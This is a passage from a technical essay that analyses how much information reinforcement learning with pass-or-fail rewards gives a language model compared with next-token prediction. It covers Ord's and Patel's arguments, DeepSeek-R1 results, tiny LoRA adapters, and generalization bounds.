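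Steps are also hard to define once a model starts to reconsider its work. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, and Kazemnejad and colleagues cut solutions at line breaks and punctuation. Neither method settles how to grade a mistake that the model corrects a page later. Guo and colleagues raised a similar problem with critics. The longer an answer is, the more likely the model is to revise or contradict its beginning, so a partial answer gives little indication of the final result. Good labels are also harder to get for long answers, since human labelers have to read every step and labeling with completions multiplies the amount of text.

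DeepSeek's success shows that outcome rewards were enough for these tasks, not that a model learns more from a final answer than it would from good step scores. Outcome rewards also had a practical advantage, because rules take little compute to run and are hard to exploit. In another of the team's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model learned much more from feedback on every token. It reached 47.0 percent on AIME when trained with outcome rewards. The same starting model reached 72.6 percent when the team instead trained it by next-token prediction on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by a larger model. But the team had those examples only because it had already trained the larger model with outcome rewards.

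The tasks were also short by the standards of the information-cost argument. The longest allowed answer was 65,536 tokens, about a fifteenth of a million, and a program could usually check it at once. Software engineering tests, however, took so long to run that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and the gains were small. DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, while DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without the reasoning training, solved 42.0 percent. On AIME, they scored 79.8 and 39.2 percent. The researchers named the time spent waiting for results, measured in machine hours, as the obstacle, rather than the amount of information in each result.

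At the same price per token, 5.3 million attempts that were each a hundred times as long would cost about $20 million. A large AI company could afford that, but the estimate assumes that the same number of attempts would be enough. Longer attempts make credit assignment harder, and if the model rarely succeeds, most groups of attempts will provide no training signal.

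## Autumn 2025: one bit per million tokens

After DeepSeek-R1, AI companies extended reinforcement learning from mathematics problems to longer work such as software engineering. In an autumn 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that this kind of training gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour than next-token prediction does. Some of the figures in his calculation are exact, some are based on measurements, and one is a guess.

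| Quantity | Ord's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most information in one token of text | 16 bits | Arithmetic, from the size of the vocabulary |
| The same, once a model knows how common each token is | 11 bits | Approximate entropy of token frequencies |
| The same, for most of pretraining | 3 bits | Estimate, with a rough check against GPT-4 |
| Most information in a pass-or-fail reward | 1 bit | Arithmetic |
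| Length of a reasoning episode | Over 10,000 tokens | Answer lengths on a mathematics test |
| Token limit for o3 on a METR task | 16 million | METR's test settings |
| Output tokens on a task that takes people 1.5 hours | 1 million | Guess |

### Three bits for a token

GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 had about 100,000. Picking one token from a list that long takes about 16 bits if all of them are equally likely, so that is the most a single prediction could teach a model that knows nothing. The figure falls to 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. It falls further as the model learns to use the context, and Ord put it at about 3 bits for most of the training.

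Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token by comparing GPT-4's storage with the amount of text it was trained on. He assumed a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and 10 trillion tokens of text, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. OpenAI has not published the parameter count or the token count. The close match surprised Ord, because it would be exact only if the model learned and stored every bit of information in the text. He guessed that two kinds of waste roughly cancelled out.

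The match disappears if we use measurements of how many bits a parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data. Random data has no patterns, so a model can only predict it better than chance by memorising it. As the datasets grew, the amount the models memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also cites an estimate of 2 bits from experiments with made-up facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. A trillion parameters would then hold 2 to 4 trillion bits, or 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token of GPT-4's training text. That is about a tenth of Ord's figure.

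The text may still offer 3 bits per token, but much of that is detail that no model could predict or use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in a dataset into structure, which a learner with limited computing power can pick up, and a remainder that looks random to that learner. They estimate the structure from the record of a training run:

$$S \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right).$$

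Here $P_i(Z_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of data just before training on it, and $P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)$ is the probability the finished model gives it. On a graph of the loss, $S$ is the area between the curve and its final level. A list of random passwords has almost no structure by this measure because the loss never falls. A single sentence repeated a million times has little because the loss falls almost at once.

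With models of up to 160 million parameters, Finzi and colleagues found that structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in web text, chess games and images, although web text had the most. Larger models usually find more. Even with unlimited compute, though, their formula for data that follows a standard scaling law gives an average of

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{\beta}$$

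per token of a dataset of $D$ tokens, where $\beta$ and $D_0$ are constants fitted to the loss. The term $(D_0/D)^\beta$ is the part of the loss that more data would remove. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3 and that part still stands at 0.1 bits per token when training ends. The model has then learned an average of about 0.04 bits of structure per token, roughly a seventieth of Ord's 3 bits. This method of estimation is also crude, and typically gives several times more than the more rigorous method in the same paper.

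### One bit for an episode

AI companies don't usually publish the length of their training episodes, so Ord used DeepSeek's test results as a guide. DeepSeek reported that the original R1 used an average of 12,000 tokens per question on the AIME mathematics test, and that an updated version used 23,000. An episode of 10,000 tokens with one bit at the end provides 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token from text. Ord noted that training would have started with shorter answers, which provide more information per token.

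He guessed that a task that takes people an hour and a half would use a million output tokens, which lowers the information from the reward to a millionth of a bit per token. The gap is then a factor of three million, which he described as on the order of a million.

The guess is hard to check because the 16 million tokens METR allowed o3 were a limit, and the model may have used far fewer. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said the organisation had set an earlier limit of 2 million high enough not to hold models back, and that performance seemed to level off quite early. When METR later gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the benefit beyond 5 million was modest.

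These limits also cover input, which can be much larger than output. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, rereading the whole record before each step and then adding 2,000 tokens to it. It reads about 10 million tokens in total, although the record never exceeds 200,000. A task with a budget of millions of tokens may therefore involve far less than a million tokens of output.

Other tasks need more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and that some tasks required up to 50 million. If Ord's guess is ten times too high or too low, the gap changes by the same factor and remains very large.

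The full bit also requires a pass rate of one half, and a model that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length does not have that pass rate on each of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if every task in the mixed group had a pass rate of one half, the reward would carry about a third of a bit on average. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because METR normally makes only six attempts per task, and a model with a pass rate of one in ten on a task will fail all six attempts 53 percent of the time.

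Ord warned that his figures are ceilings, and that a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee more learning. The corrections to the 3 bits show how far below the ceiling a model can fall. But he also pointed out that a model would have to get less than one bit from every million tokens of text to learn as little per token as a million-token episode allows. GPT-4 would then have ended up with less than one bit of real information per 100,000 parameters. Even at 0.04 bits per token instead of 3, the gap is a factor of 40,000.

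Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, wrote about training models to manage month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to ..." But a month is how long such a project would take a person. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a company can run thousands of attempts at once. The information-cost argument is about the compute those attempts use, and running them in parallel does not reduce it.

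### When success is rare

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up the subject in November 2025. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats his version and Ord's together as the standard argument. Patel split the quantity of interest into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}.$$

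A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and in reinforcement learning a sample is one episode. Ord was mainly concerned with the first factor, samples per FLOP, which falls as episodes get longer. Patel concentrated on the second, bits per sample, which depends on the pass rate $p$.

For a pass-or-fail reward, that factor is at most the entropy $H(p)$, which is the average of the bits from a pass and the bits from a failure, weighted by how often each happens.

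| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode, $H(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The values are the same for pass rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, with the columns for passes and failures swapped. Ord noted in a footnote that this could be a problem for developers who want a model to be more than 99 percent reliable, because the model would have to train on tasks it almost always passes.

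Patel compared learning from a reward with being told the right answer. Suppose the answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing the right token provides 16.6 bits. Guessing a token and learning whether it was right provides 0.00018 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong and a wrong guess rules out only one token.

A pass-or-fail reward can't contain more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess passes. On a graph with an ordinary scale for the pass rate, the reward seems to compare well with the right answer, and to carry more information above a pass rate of one half. Several readers pointed out that this advantage isn't real. Patel's graph compared the information from one particular answer with an average over passes and failures, and the advantage disappears if we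 average both. For example, suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and guesses in those proportions. The right answer then provides an average of 1.30 bits, and the reward provides 0.89.

Patel then redrew the graph with the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, where the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 is as wide as the range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1. He reasoned from scaling laws that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. On this scale, the range where a reward provides a useful amount of information is a thin strip at the right-hand edge, and a model would spend most of its training outside it.

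The choice of scale is questionable. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls. They do not imply that the pass rate on a task rises tenfold for each fixed amount of compute. For a model that already does fairly well, tenfold reductions in the error rate may be a better measure. On that scale, raising the pass rate from 90 to 99 percent covers the same distance as raising it from zero to 90, and the useful range looks much wider.

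The logarithmic graph would describe a model that had to climb from almost no successes by reinforcement learning alone. Developers don't usually train language models this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a pass rate of 15.6 percent on AIME, at which each attempt can provide up to 0.62 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work* accepts Patel's point that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning can work, and describes how developers achieve one through "mid-training", in which the model predicts text that resembles the behaviour they want.

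Low pass rates also make the updates noisy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 attempts at a time. At a pass rate of one half, such a batch contains about 256 passes, and the number usually varies by only about 11. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, 60 percent of batches contain no pass at all. When a pass appears in a GRPO group of 16, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26, so the single pass has as much weight as all the failures together.

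Patel originally treated the difficulty of finding a success as a loss of information on top of the low entropy. He corrected this after a reader noticed the mistake, and added a footnote. The entropy already accounts for the rarity of passes, because it multiplies the information in a pass by the probability of getting one. The noise is a separate problem, since the little information available arrives all at once in a few batches.

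### A task of 20 steps

Long tasks often combine both problems. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. If each step takes 50,000 tokens, an episode takes a million. The pass rate is

$$p = 0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The first success takes $1/p$ episodes on average, or just over a million, which comes to about a trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the text that Ord assumed for all of GPT-4's pretraining. Half the time the first success takes fewer than 727,000 episodes, but there is a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 3.1 million.

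A success provides 20 bits, one for each step the model had an even chance of getting wrong. On average, the reward provides about 0.00002 bits per episode, or $2 \times 10^{-11}$ bits per token, which is about 150 billion times less than 3 bits per token. The length of the episodes accounts for a factor of three million, and the rarity of success accounts for another factor of 49,000.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the model is at each step.

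| Success rate per step | Expected episodes to first success | Tokens to first success | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | 1 trillion | 0.00002 |
| 60% | 27,351 | 27 billion | 0.0006 |
| 70% | 1,253 | 1.3 billion | 0.009 |
| 80% | 87 | 87 million | 0.09 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 million | 0.53 |

When a model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, reinforcement learning on the whole task is feasible, because about one attempt in eight succeeds. At 50 percent, it is nearly impossible. A model that is only slightly better at each step can therefore need far less compute to train on the whole task, which is one reason developers choose tasks that a model already passes some of the time.

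The example assumes that a mistake is final, but on many tasks a model can notice an error and try again. If it notices every failed step and gets one more try, its success rate per step rises from 50 to 75 percent. It then needs about 315 episodes on average instead of a million, although each episode is about 50 percent longer. If a wrong step instead stops the program at once, the average episode in the original example lasts only two steps, and the total falls from a trillion tokens to about 100 billion.

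### Reward levels, groups and generation

A finer reward is the most obvious way to get more information out of an episode. Ord pointed out that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Even with all 32, a million-token episode would provide about 94,000 times less information per token than text. Each extra bit requires twice as many possible scores, so a single score at the end can't add information as fast as episodes get longer, though feedback at many points within the episode could.

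Making more attempts at the same problem does not raise the information per token either. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem with one right answer, and the attempts end in four different answers. Either one of the four is right or none is, so there are only five possible sets of rewards, and the whole group provides at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, instead of 16. On software tasks, many different programs can pass the same tests, so each new attempt may add as much as one bit, but it also takes a full episode of compute. Groups are useful because comparing the attempts makes the update less noisy.

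Ord counted one forward and one backward pass per token for both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning also has to generate its episodes, which raises its total from about $6N$ to $8N$ operations per token and increases chip time by a larger factor. If generation takes 70 to 90 percent of each training step, as in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite, the step takes about 3 to 10 times as long as it would without generation. Ord's main figure is per hour of training, so he probably understated the gap on this point.

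An agent also saves time by reading files and test results in bulk, which is much faster than generating the same number of tokens. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero, so a developer can skip the training pass and use $2N$ operations per token instead of $8N$. In the 20-step example nearly every group would fail, so this would save almost three quarters of the operations. All of these adjustments are much smaller than the factors from episode length or the rarity of success.

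### Bits about text and bits about a task

The most serious objection, which Ord acknowledged, is that a bit of text and a bit of reward may differ in value. A bit of text reduces uncertainty about the next token, while a bit of reward reduces uncertainty about whether an attempt succeeded. Knowing whether you succeeded at a task is nearly always useful for that task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little use. Ord concluded that the information argument might be much weaker than it first seems. His best guess was that reinforcement learning would still produce deep skills, but in a narrower range of subjects.

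*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text is noise for any particular task, whereas every update from a reward is aimed at success. Its main evidence is a method in which a model makes many attempts and then trains on the successful ones by next-token prediction. This method has an error signal at every token, so by a simple count of bits per token it should do much better than policy gradients, but in practice it does worse.

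That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The model wrote the successful attempts itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed, and that comes from the same reward a policy gradient uses. The method also discards the failures. Its poor results show that an error signal at every token is not the same as information at every token, but we can't infer from them how useful the bits in other people's writing are.

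If a model learns 0.04 bits per token from text, a million tokens teach it 40,000 bits, while a million-token episode teaches it at most one. The text therefore teaches more about a task if more than one in 40,000 of its bits helps with that task. For a software task, pages about programming probably exceed that fraction easily.

But a model that is ready for reinforcement learning has already trained on most of those pages, so the relevant quantity is how much the next million tokens would add. In the scaling-law formula, the average amount learned per token falls as the dataset grows, and with $\beta$ at 0.3 it halves for every tenfold increase. More web text may also be the wrong kind. *How Can LLM RL Work* notes that the internet has too few examples of an agent carrying out a task for a model to learn that behaviour well. A reward gives a model information about its own current attempts,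 which no existing text describes.

Counting bits this way also ignores what a learner can gain by computing. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, but its network ended up with megabytes of information about how to play. Their explanation is that computation can create information for a learner that could not have worked out the consequences of the rules in advance. The ceiling on a pass-or-fail reward still holds, since it applies only to the result. But a model also computes a great deal during a long episode, and a training method that used the intermediate results could teach it more than the reward does.

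With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the shortage of bits still limits how much training can change a model. *How Can LLM RL Work* concedes this, and concludes that reinforcement learning can succeed only where the change from the starting model takes relatively few bits. Reinforcement learning could not, for example, teach a model a language from scratch.

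## September 2025 to July 2026: how few bits a new skill needs

A reward's entropy limits how much information each attempt can supply. Whether that makes reinforcement learning impractical on long tasks also depends on how much information a new skill requires. Between September 2025 and July 2026, several research groups studied this by restricting how much a model could change during reinforcement learning. In mathematics, where they ran most of their tests, some models kept most of the improvement when all the changes to the model fit in a few hundred bytes.

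### Adapters with three million parameters

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\gamma$ is a constant. A square matrix 4,096 wide has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192 parameters, though every row of the correction has to be a multiple of the same row.

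Thinking Machines compared adapters with full training, in which every weight can change. Small adapters fell behind in next-token prediction on large datasets as they ran out of capacity, but they kept up in reinforcement learning. On MATH and GSM8K, a rank-1 adapter for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within noise. The company chose Llama because Alibaba had pretrained its Qwen models on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model on harder problems, adapters of different sizes again progressed almost identically to full training, and the model learned to backtrack and check its work with either method.

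Thinking Machines had expected this result after counting bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and each attempt earned a reward carrying at most one bit, for a total of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for the model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten for every bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that run too.

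These budgets cover all the information the rewards add. Suppose you have the starting model, the problems, the training program, its random seeds, and hardware that always rounds numbers the same way. You could then rebuild the finished model exactly from a list of 320,000 passes and failures, even if training had changed all 8 billion weights.

The rank-1 result is a weak test of this reasoning, though. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites as a measured capacity, 3 million parameters can store 6 million bits. That is almost twenty times as much as the rewards could carry, so the parameters would have had room even if the model had needed to learn far more than the rewards could provide.

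### Thirteen parameters and eight problems

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used far smaller adapters. Their method, TinyLoRA, first breaks each frozen matrix into simple components and keeps the few largest (two, in the main experiments), written as $U\Sigma V^\top$. It then trains only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$ in the correction

$$U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^\top,$$

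which it adds to $W$. The $P_i$ are random matrices that never change. Different layers can share the same $v_i$, so the update to an entire model can be as small as one number.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 word problems in three passes, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in all. They compared GRPO with next-token prediction on written solutions.

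| Trained parameters | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is about one bit for every 430 attempts. Next-token prediction worked best with at least a million parameters.

The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned. In the paper's second set of tests, the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raises that to only 91.8 percent. The second baseline comes from another team's evaluation, so differences in the prompt or in how the program read the answers may explain part of the first gain.

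The second set of tests covers harder problems and better shows how much so few parameters can achieve. Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Full training raised the average from 40.3 to 55.2 percent. Updating 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of that gain, and updating 196 achieved 87 percent. For a version of the model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, full training produced a larger gain of 22 points, but updating 196 parameters achieved only 29 percent of it.

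Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a broader reason for caution. Its authors found that several widely cited gains shrank a lot or disappeared when they matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the dataset versions, and checked the pretraining data for test problems.

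Another way to limit the information is to use fewer problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on eight mathematics problems, repeating them for hundreds of steps. When the training reward levelled off, the model's accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems had risen by 32 points. At the same step, a run with 2,048 problems had done no better on average across the mathematics benchmarks.

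The rewards can't carry more information than the eight right answers, however many attempts the model makes. If each answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, the limit would be 80 bits for the whole run. The problems also matter because they determine what the model practises, but the rewards can't have taught it much mathematics it didn't already know.

### Updates that fit in a kilobyte

If an update has a short enough description, we can prove that it will work on new problems. At most $2^C$ updates have a $C$-bit description. When $C$ is much smaller than the number of training problems, it is very unlikely that any of them would do well on all those problems by luck.

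*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* turned this idea into a guarantee for language models. Let $m$ be the number of training problems, drawn at random, and $n$ the number of attempts at each when measuring accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update satisfies

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

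For mathematics, the team had 456,285 problems, an update of 7,726 bits, 64 attempts per problem and $\delta = 0.05$. The subtracted term is then about 8.6 percentage points. Estimating the accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points.

A guarantee this tight requires an update of at most a few kilobytes, which Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes as more than 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter. To produce an update this small, the team first used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, with 102,400 attempts in each subject. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 parameters to imitate it through on-policy distillation, in which the model with the larger adapter scored every token written by the model with the smaller one. Finally, they rounded each of the smaller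 adapter's parameters to one of five values and compressed the list.

| Subject | Compressed update |
|---|---|
| Programming | 3,426 bits (428 bytes) |
| General knowledge | 3,710 bits (464 bytes) |
| Mathematics | 7,726 bits (966 bytes) |
| Database queries | 7,987 bits (998 bytes) |

The compressed models kept 84 to 97 percent of the larger adapters' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the untrained model's. These results extend the evidence beyond mathematics, although the guarantee holds only for new problems of the kind used in training.

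The size of the finished update doesn't measure how much information it takes to find it. When the team trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15 percent on average. An update of under a kilobyte could hold the skill, but the team had trouble finding one that good with a pass-or-fail reward unless they also used a larger adapter and feedback on every token.

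### Ten bits and a thousand attempts

The compressed sizes are measurements of particular updates. We can also calculate the smallest change in a model's behaviour that success requires. Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that a model produces the attempt $\tau$ at some task, and let $p$ be its pass rate. Now imagine generating attempts and throwing away all the failures. The attempts that remain have the distribution

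$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau)}{p} \text{ if } \tau \text{ succeeds, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The standard measure of how far one distribution $q$ has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log_2 \frac{q(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}$, in bits. For $\pi^*$ the ratio is $1/p$ at every successful attempt, so

$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

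No other way of always succeeding involves a smaller change. For any distribution $q$ that contains only successes,

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi) = \log_2\frac{1}{p} + D(q\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and the last term is never negative. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore has to move by about 10 bits to succeed every time. Getting to 90 percent takes 8.5 bits. The length of the attempt makes no difference except through the pass rate.

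Policy gradients tend to find changes close to this minimum. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves in a simplified setting that policy gradients converge to the successful behaviour with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, reinforcement learning damaged the model's other abilities much less than training on supplied solutions did when both reached the same accuracy on the new task.

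A small change can still be expensive to find. The first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which grows much faster than $\log_2(1/p)$.

| Pass rate | Change needed | Expected attempts to first success | Tokens, at a million per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 2 million |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 10 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |

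The entropy of the rewards is consistent with both columns. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, each reward provides 0.0114 bits on average, so 1,000 attempts provide 11.4 bits, slightly more than the change requires. Each time the pass rate halves, the change needed grows by one bit and the search takes twice as long.

In the blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a simple network had to memorise one number between 1 and $N$. With supervised learning, which showed it the number, the network took two episodes whatever $N$ was. With reinforcement learning, which only told it whether its guess was right, it took 19 episodes for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$. The number contains 3.3, 6.6 and 9.0 bits respectively.

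The size of a change in behaviour also differs from the number of bits needed to describe the new weights. Suppose a model has a pass rate of one in 1,000 on each of 10,000 tasks. If each task is to recite a different, unrelated password, the weights have to store about 10 bits per password, or 100,000 in total. If the model instead fails the tasks because it stops reasoning too early, one small change might fix them all. The tiny updates that Morris and colleagues found suggest that mathematics training is more like the second case. The researchers propose that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

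A million-fold disadvantage in bits per token does not by itself make training on a long task unaffordable. Suppose a skill takes 8,000 bits, about the size of the largest compressed update, and each million-token attempt supplies half a bit. If the model used every bit, it would need 16,000 attempts, or 16 billion tokens. That is about one six-hundredth of the 10 trillion tokens that Ord assumed for GPT-4's pretraining. Actual training uses information much less efficiently, but even the 102,400 attempts behind each compressed update would total about 100 billion tokens at that length, or 1 percent of the pretraining text. However, generating text takes more chip time than reading it, and longer attempts may require many more repetitions because credit assignment gets harder.

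### Signal, noise and a model's own successes

Reinforcement learning is surprisingly fast on a pretrained model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that it can bring large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. The paper attributes this speed to the fact that a reward contains a smaller share of noise than text does.

The essay compares pretraining to a descent through a landscape of valleys with smaller valleys inside them. Noise in the updates keeps the model from settling into the smaller ones. Lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining reduces the noise, and the loss drops quickly across all kinds of text. On this account, reinforcement learning would produce a similar drop for one kind of task. Morris and colleagues gave a related account five months earlier. When a model makes many attempts, features that help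 it succeed correlate with higher rewards, so their effects add up, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A written solution has no reward to distinguish the useful steps from the incidental wording, so the model has to learn both.

Learning from a reward is also noisy, because the update applies the result to every token in the attempt. Most of a single update may be noise, and the useful part emerges only from averaging. The essay partly concedes this in a footnote on variance.

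The essay also attributes the poor results of fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts to noise from predicting tokens. This is unlikely, because the method is mathematically close to a policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the policy gradient makes an ordinary next-token-prediction update on each success and ignores failures. Subtracting the expected reward doesn't change the average direction of the update. For a single problem and fresh attempts, both methods therefore push the model in the same direction on average, through the same tokens. Any difference in results must come from something else, such as old attempts, noisier updates or the weight given to each problem.

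Published experiments disagree about how large the difference is. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on successful attempts was competitive with GRPO and PPO. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that this worked about as well as GRPO, provided the attempts came from the current model.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found that GRPO did clearly better than fine-tuning when the successes used for fine-tuning came from the original model. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then compute a count, sum or median. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 100 problems, and each method used 19,200 attempts. For fine-tuning, Chaudhry generated all the attempts in advance and tried nine settings, whereas GRPO used one standard recipe and generated new attempts at each of its 300 steps. On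 300 new problems, the starting model got 67.3 percent right, the fine-tuned model 69.6 percent and the GRPO model 78.8 percent.

In a second comparison, on 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 points. Refreshing the successes twice during fine-tuning, for three rounds in total, recovered 3.2 of those points. Most of the gap remains unexplained, but three rounds are far fewer than 300. Easy problems also dominated the fine-tuning data. Only 595 of the 7,961 successes in the full set came from hard problems, which accounted for most of GRPO's gain. The experiment covers one synthetic task and one model, and it doesn't separate the effects of fresh attempts, failures and weighting.

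The noise explanation is more plausible for text written by someone else. It fits TinyLoRA's result that learning from written solutions takes many more parameters. But when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outputs of another model trained with reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model matched reinforcement learning in accuracy and in how much it forgot. That suggests the choice of text matters more than whether the error signal comes from a reward or from each token.

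### Depth and breadth

Ord expected the shortage of bits to make models' new skills deep but narrow. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he cited DeepMind's Atari agents, which became superhuman at individual games but usually got worse at one game when they trained on another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, and it gave models abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expected fewer such surprises as companies spent more on reinforcement learning.

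The difference in total information supports him. At roughly 0.04 bits per token, a model learns 400 billion bits from 10 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. That could be enough for hundreds of separate skills the size of the compressed updates, but it is far too little to cover everything people write about.

Experiments show more transfer than the Atari example suggests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds* also tested each compressed model on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was above the untrained model's. Mathematics training helped most, with a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge, while training on database queries lowered the figure for mathematics by 4 points. Part of the gain on general knowledge may come from the answer format, because the tests counted an answer only if the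 model put it in a box, as is common in mathematics.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports transfer among closely related tasks. A model with 0.8 billion parameters learned from one collection of questions to answer questions with a search tool. Its average score on seven benchmarks, six of which it had never trained on, rose from 9 percent to between 27 and 31 percent. Rahman and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on eight puzzles about graphs and grids, and its score on MATH problems rose by 21 points. The puzzles are very unlikely to have taught it algebra, so it probably learned something more general about how to reason or present an answer.

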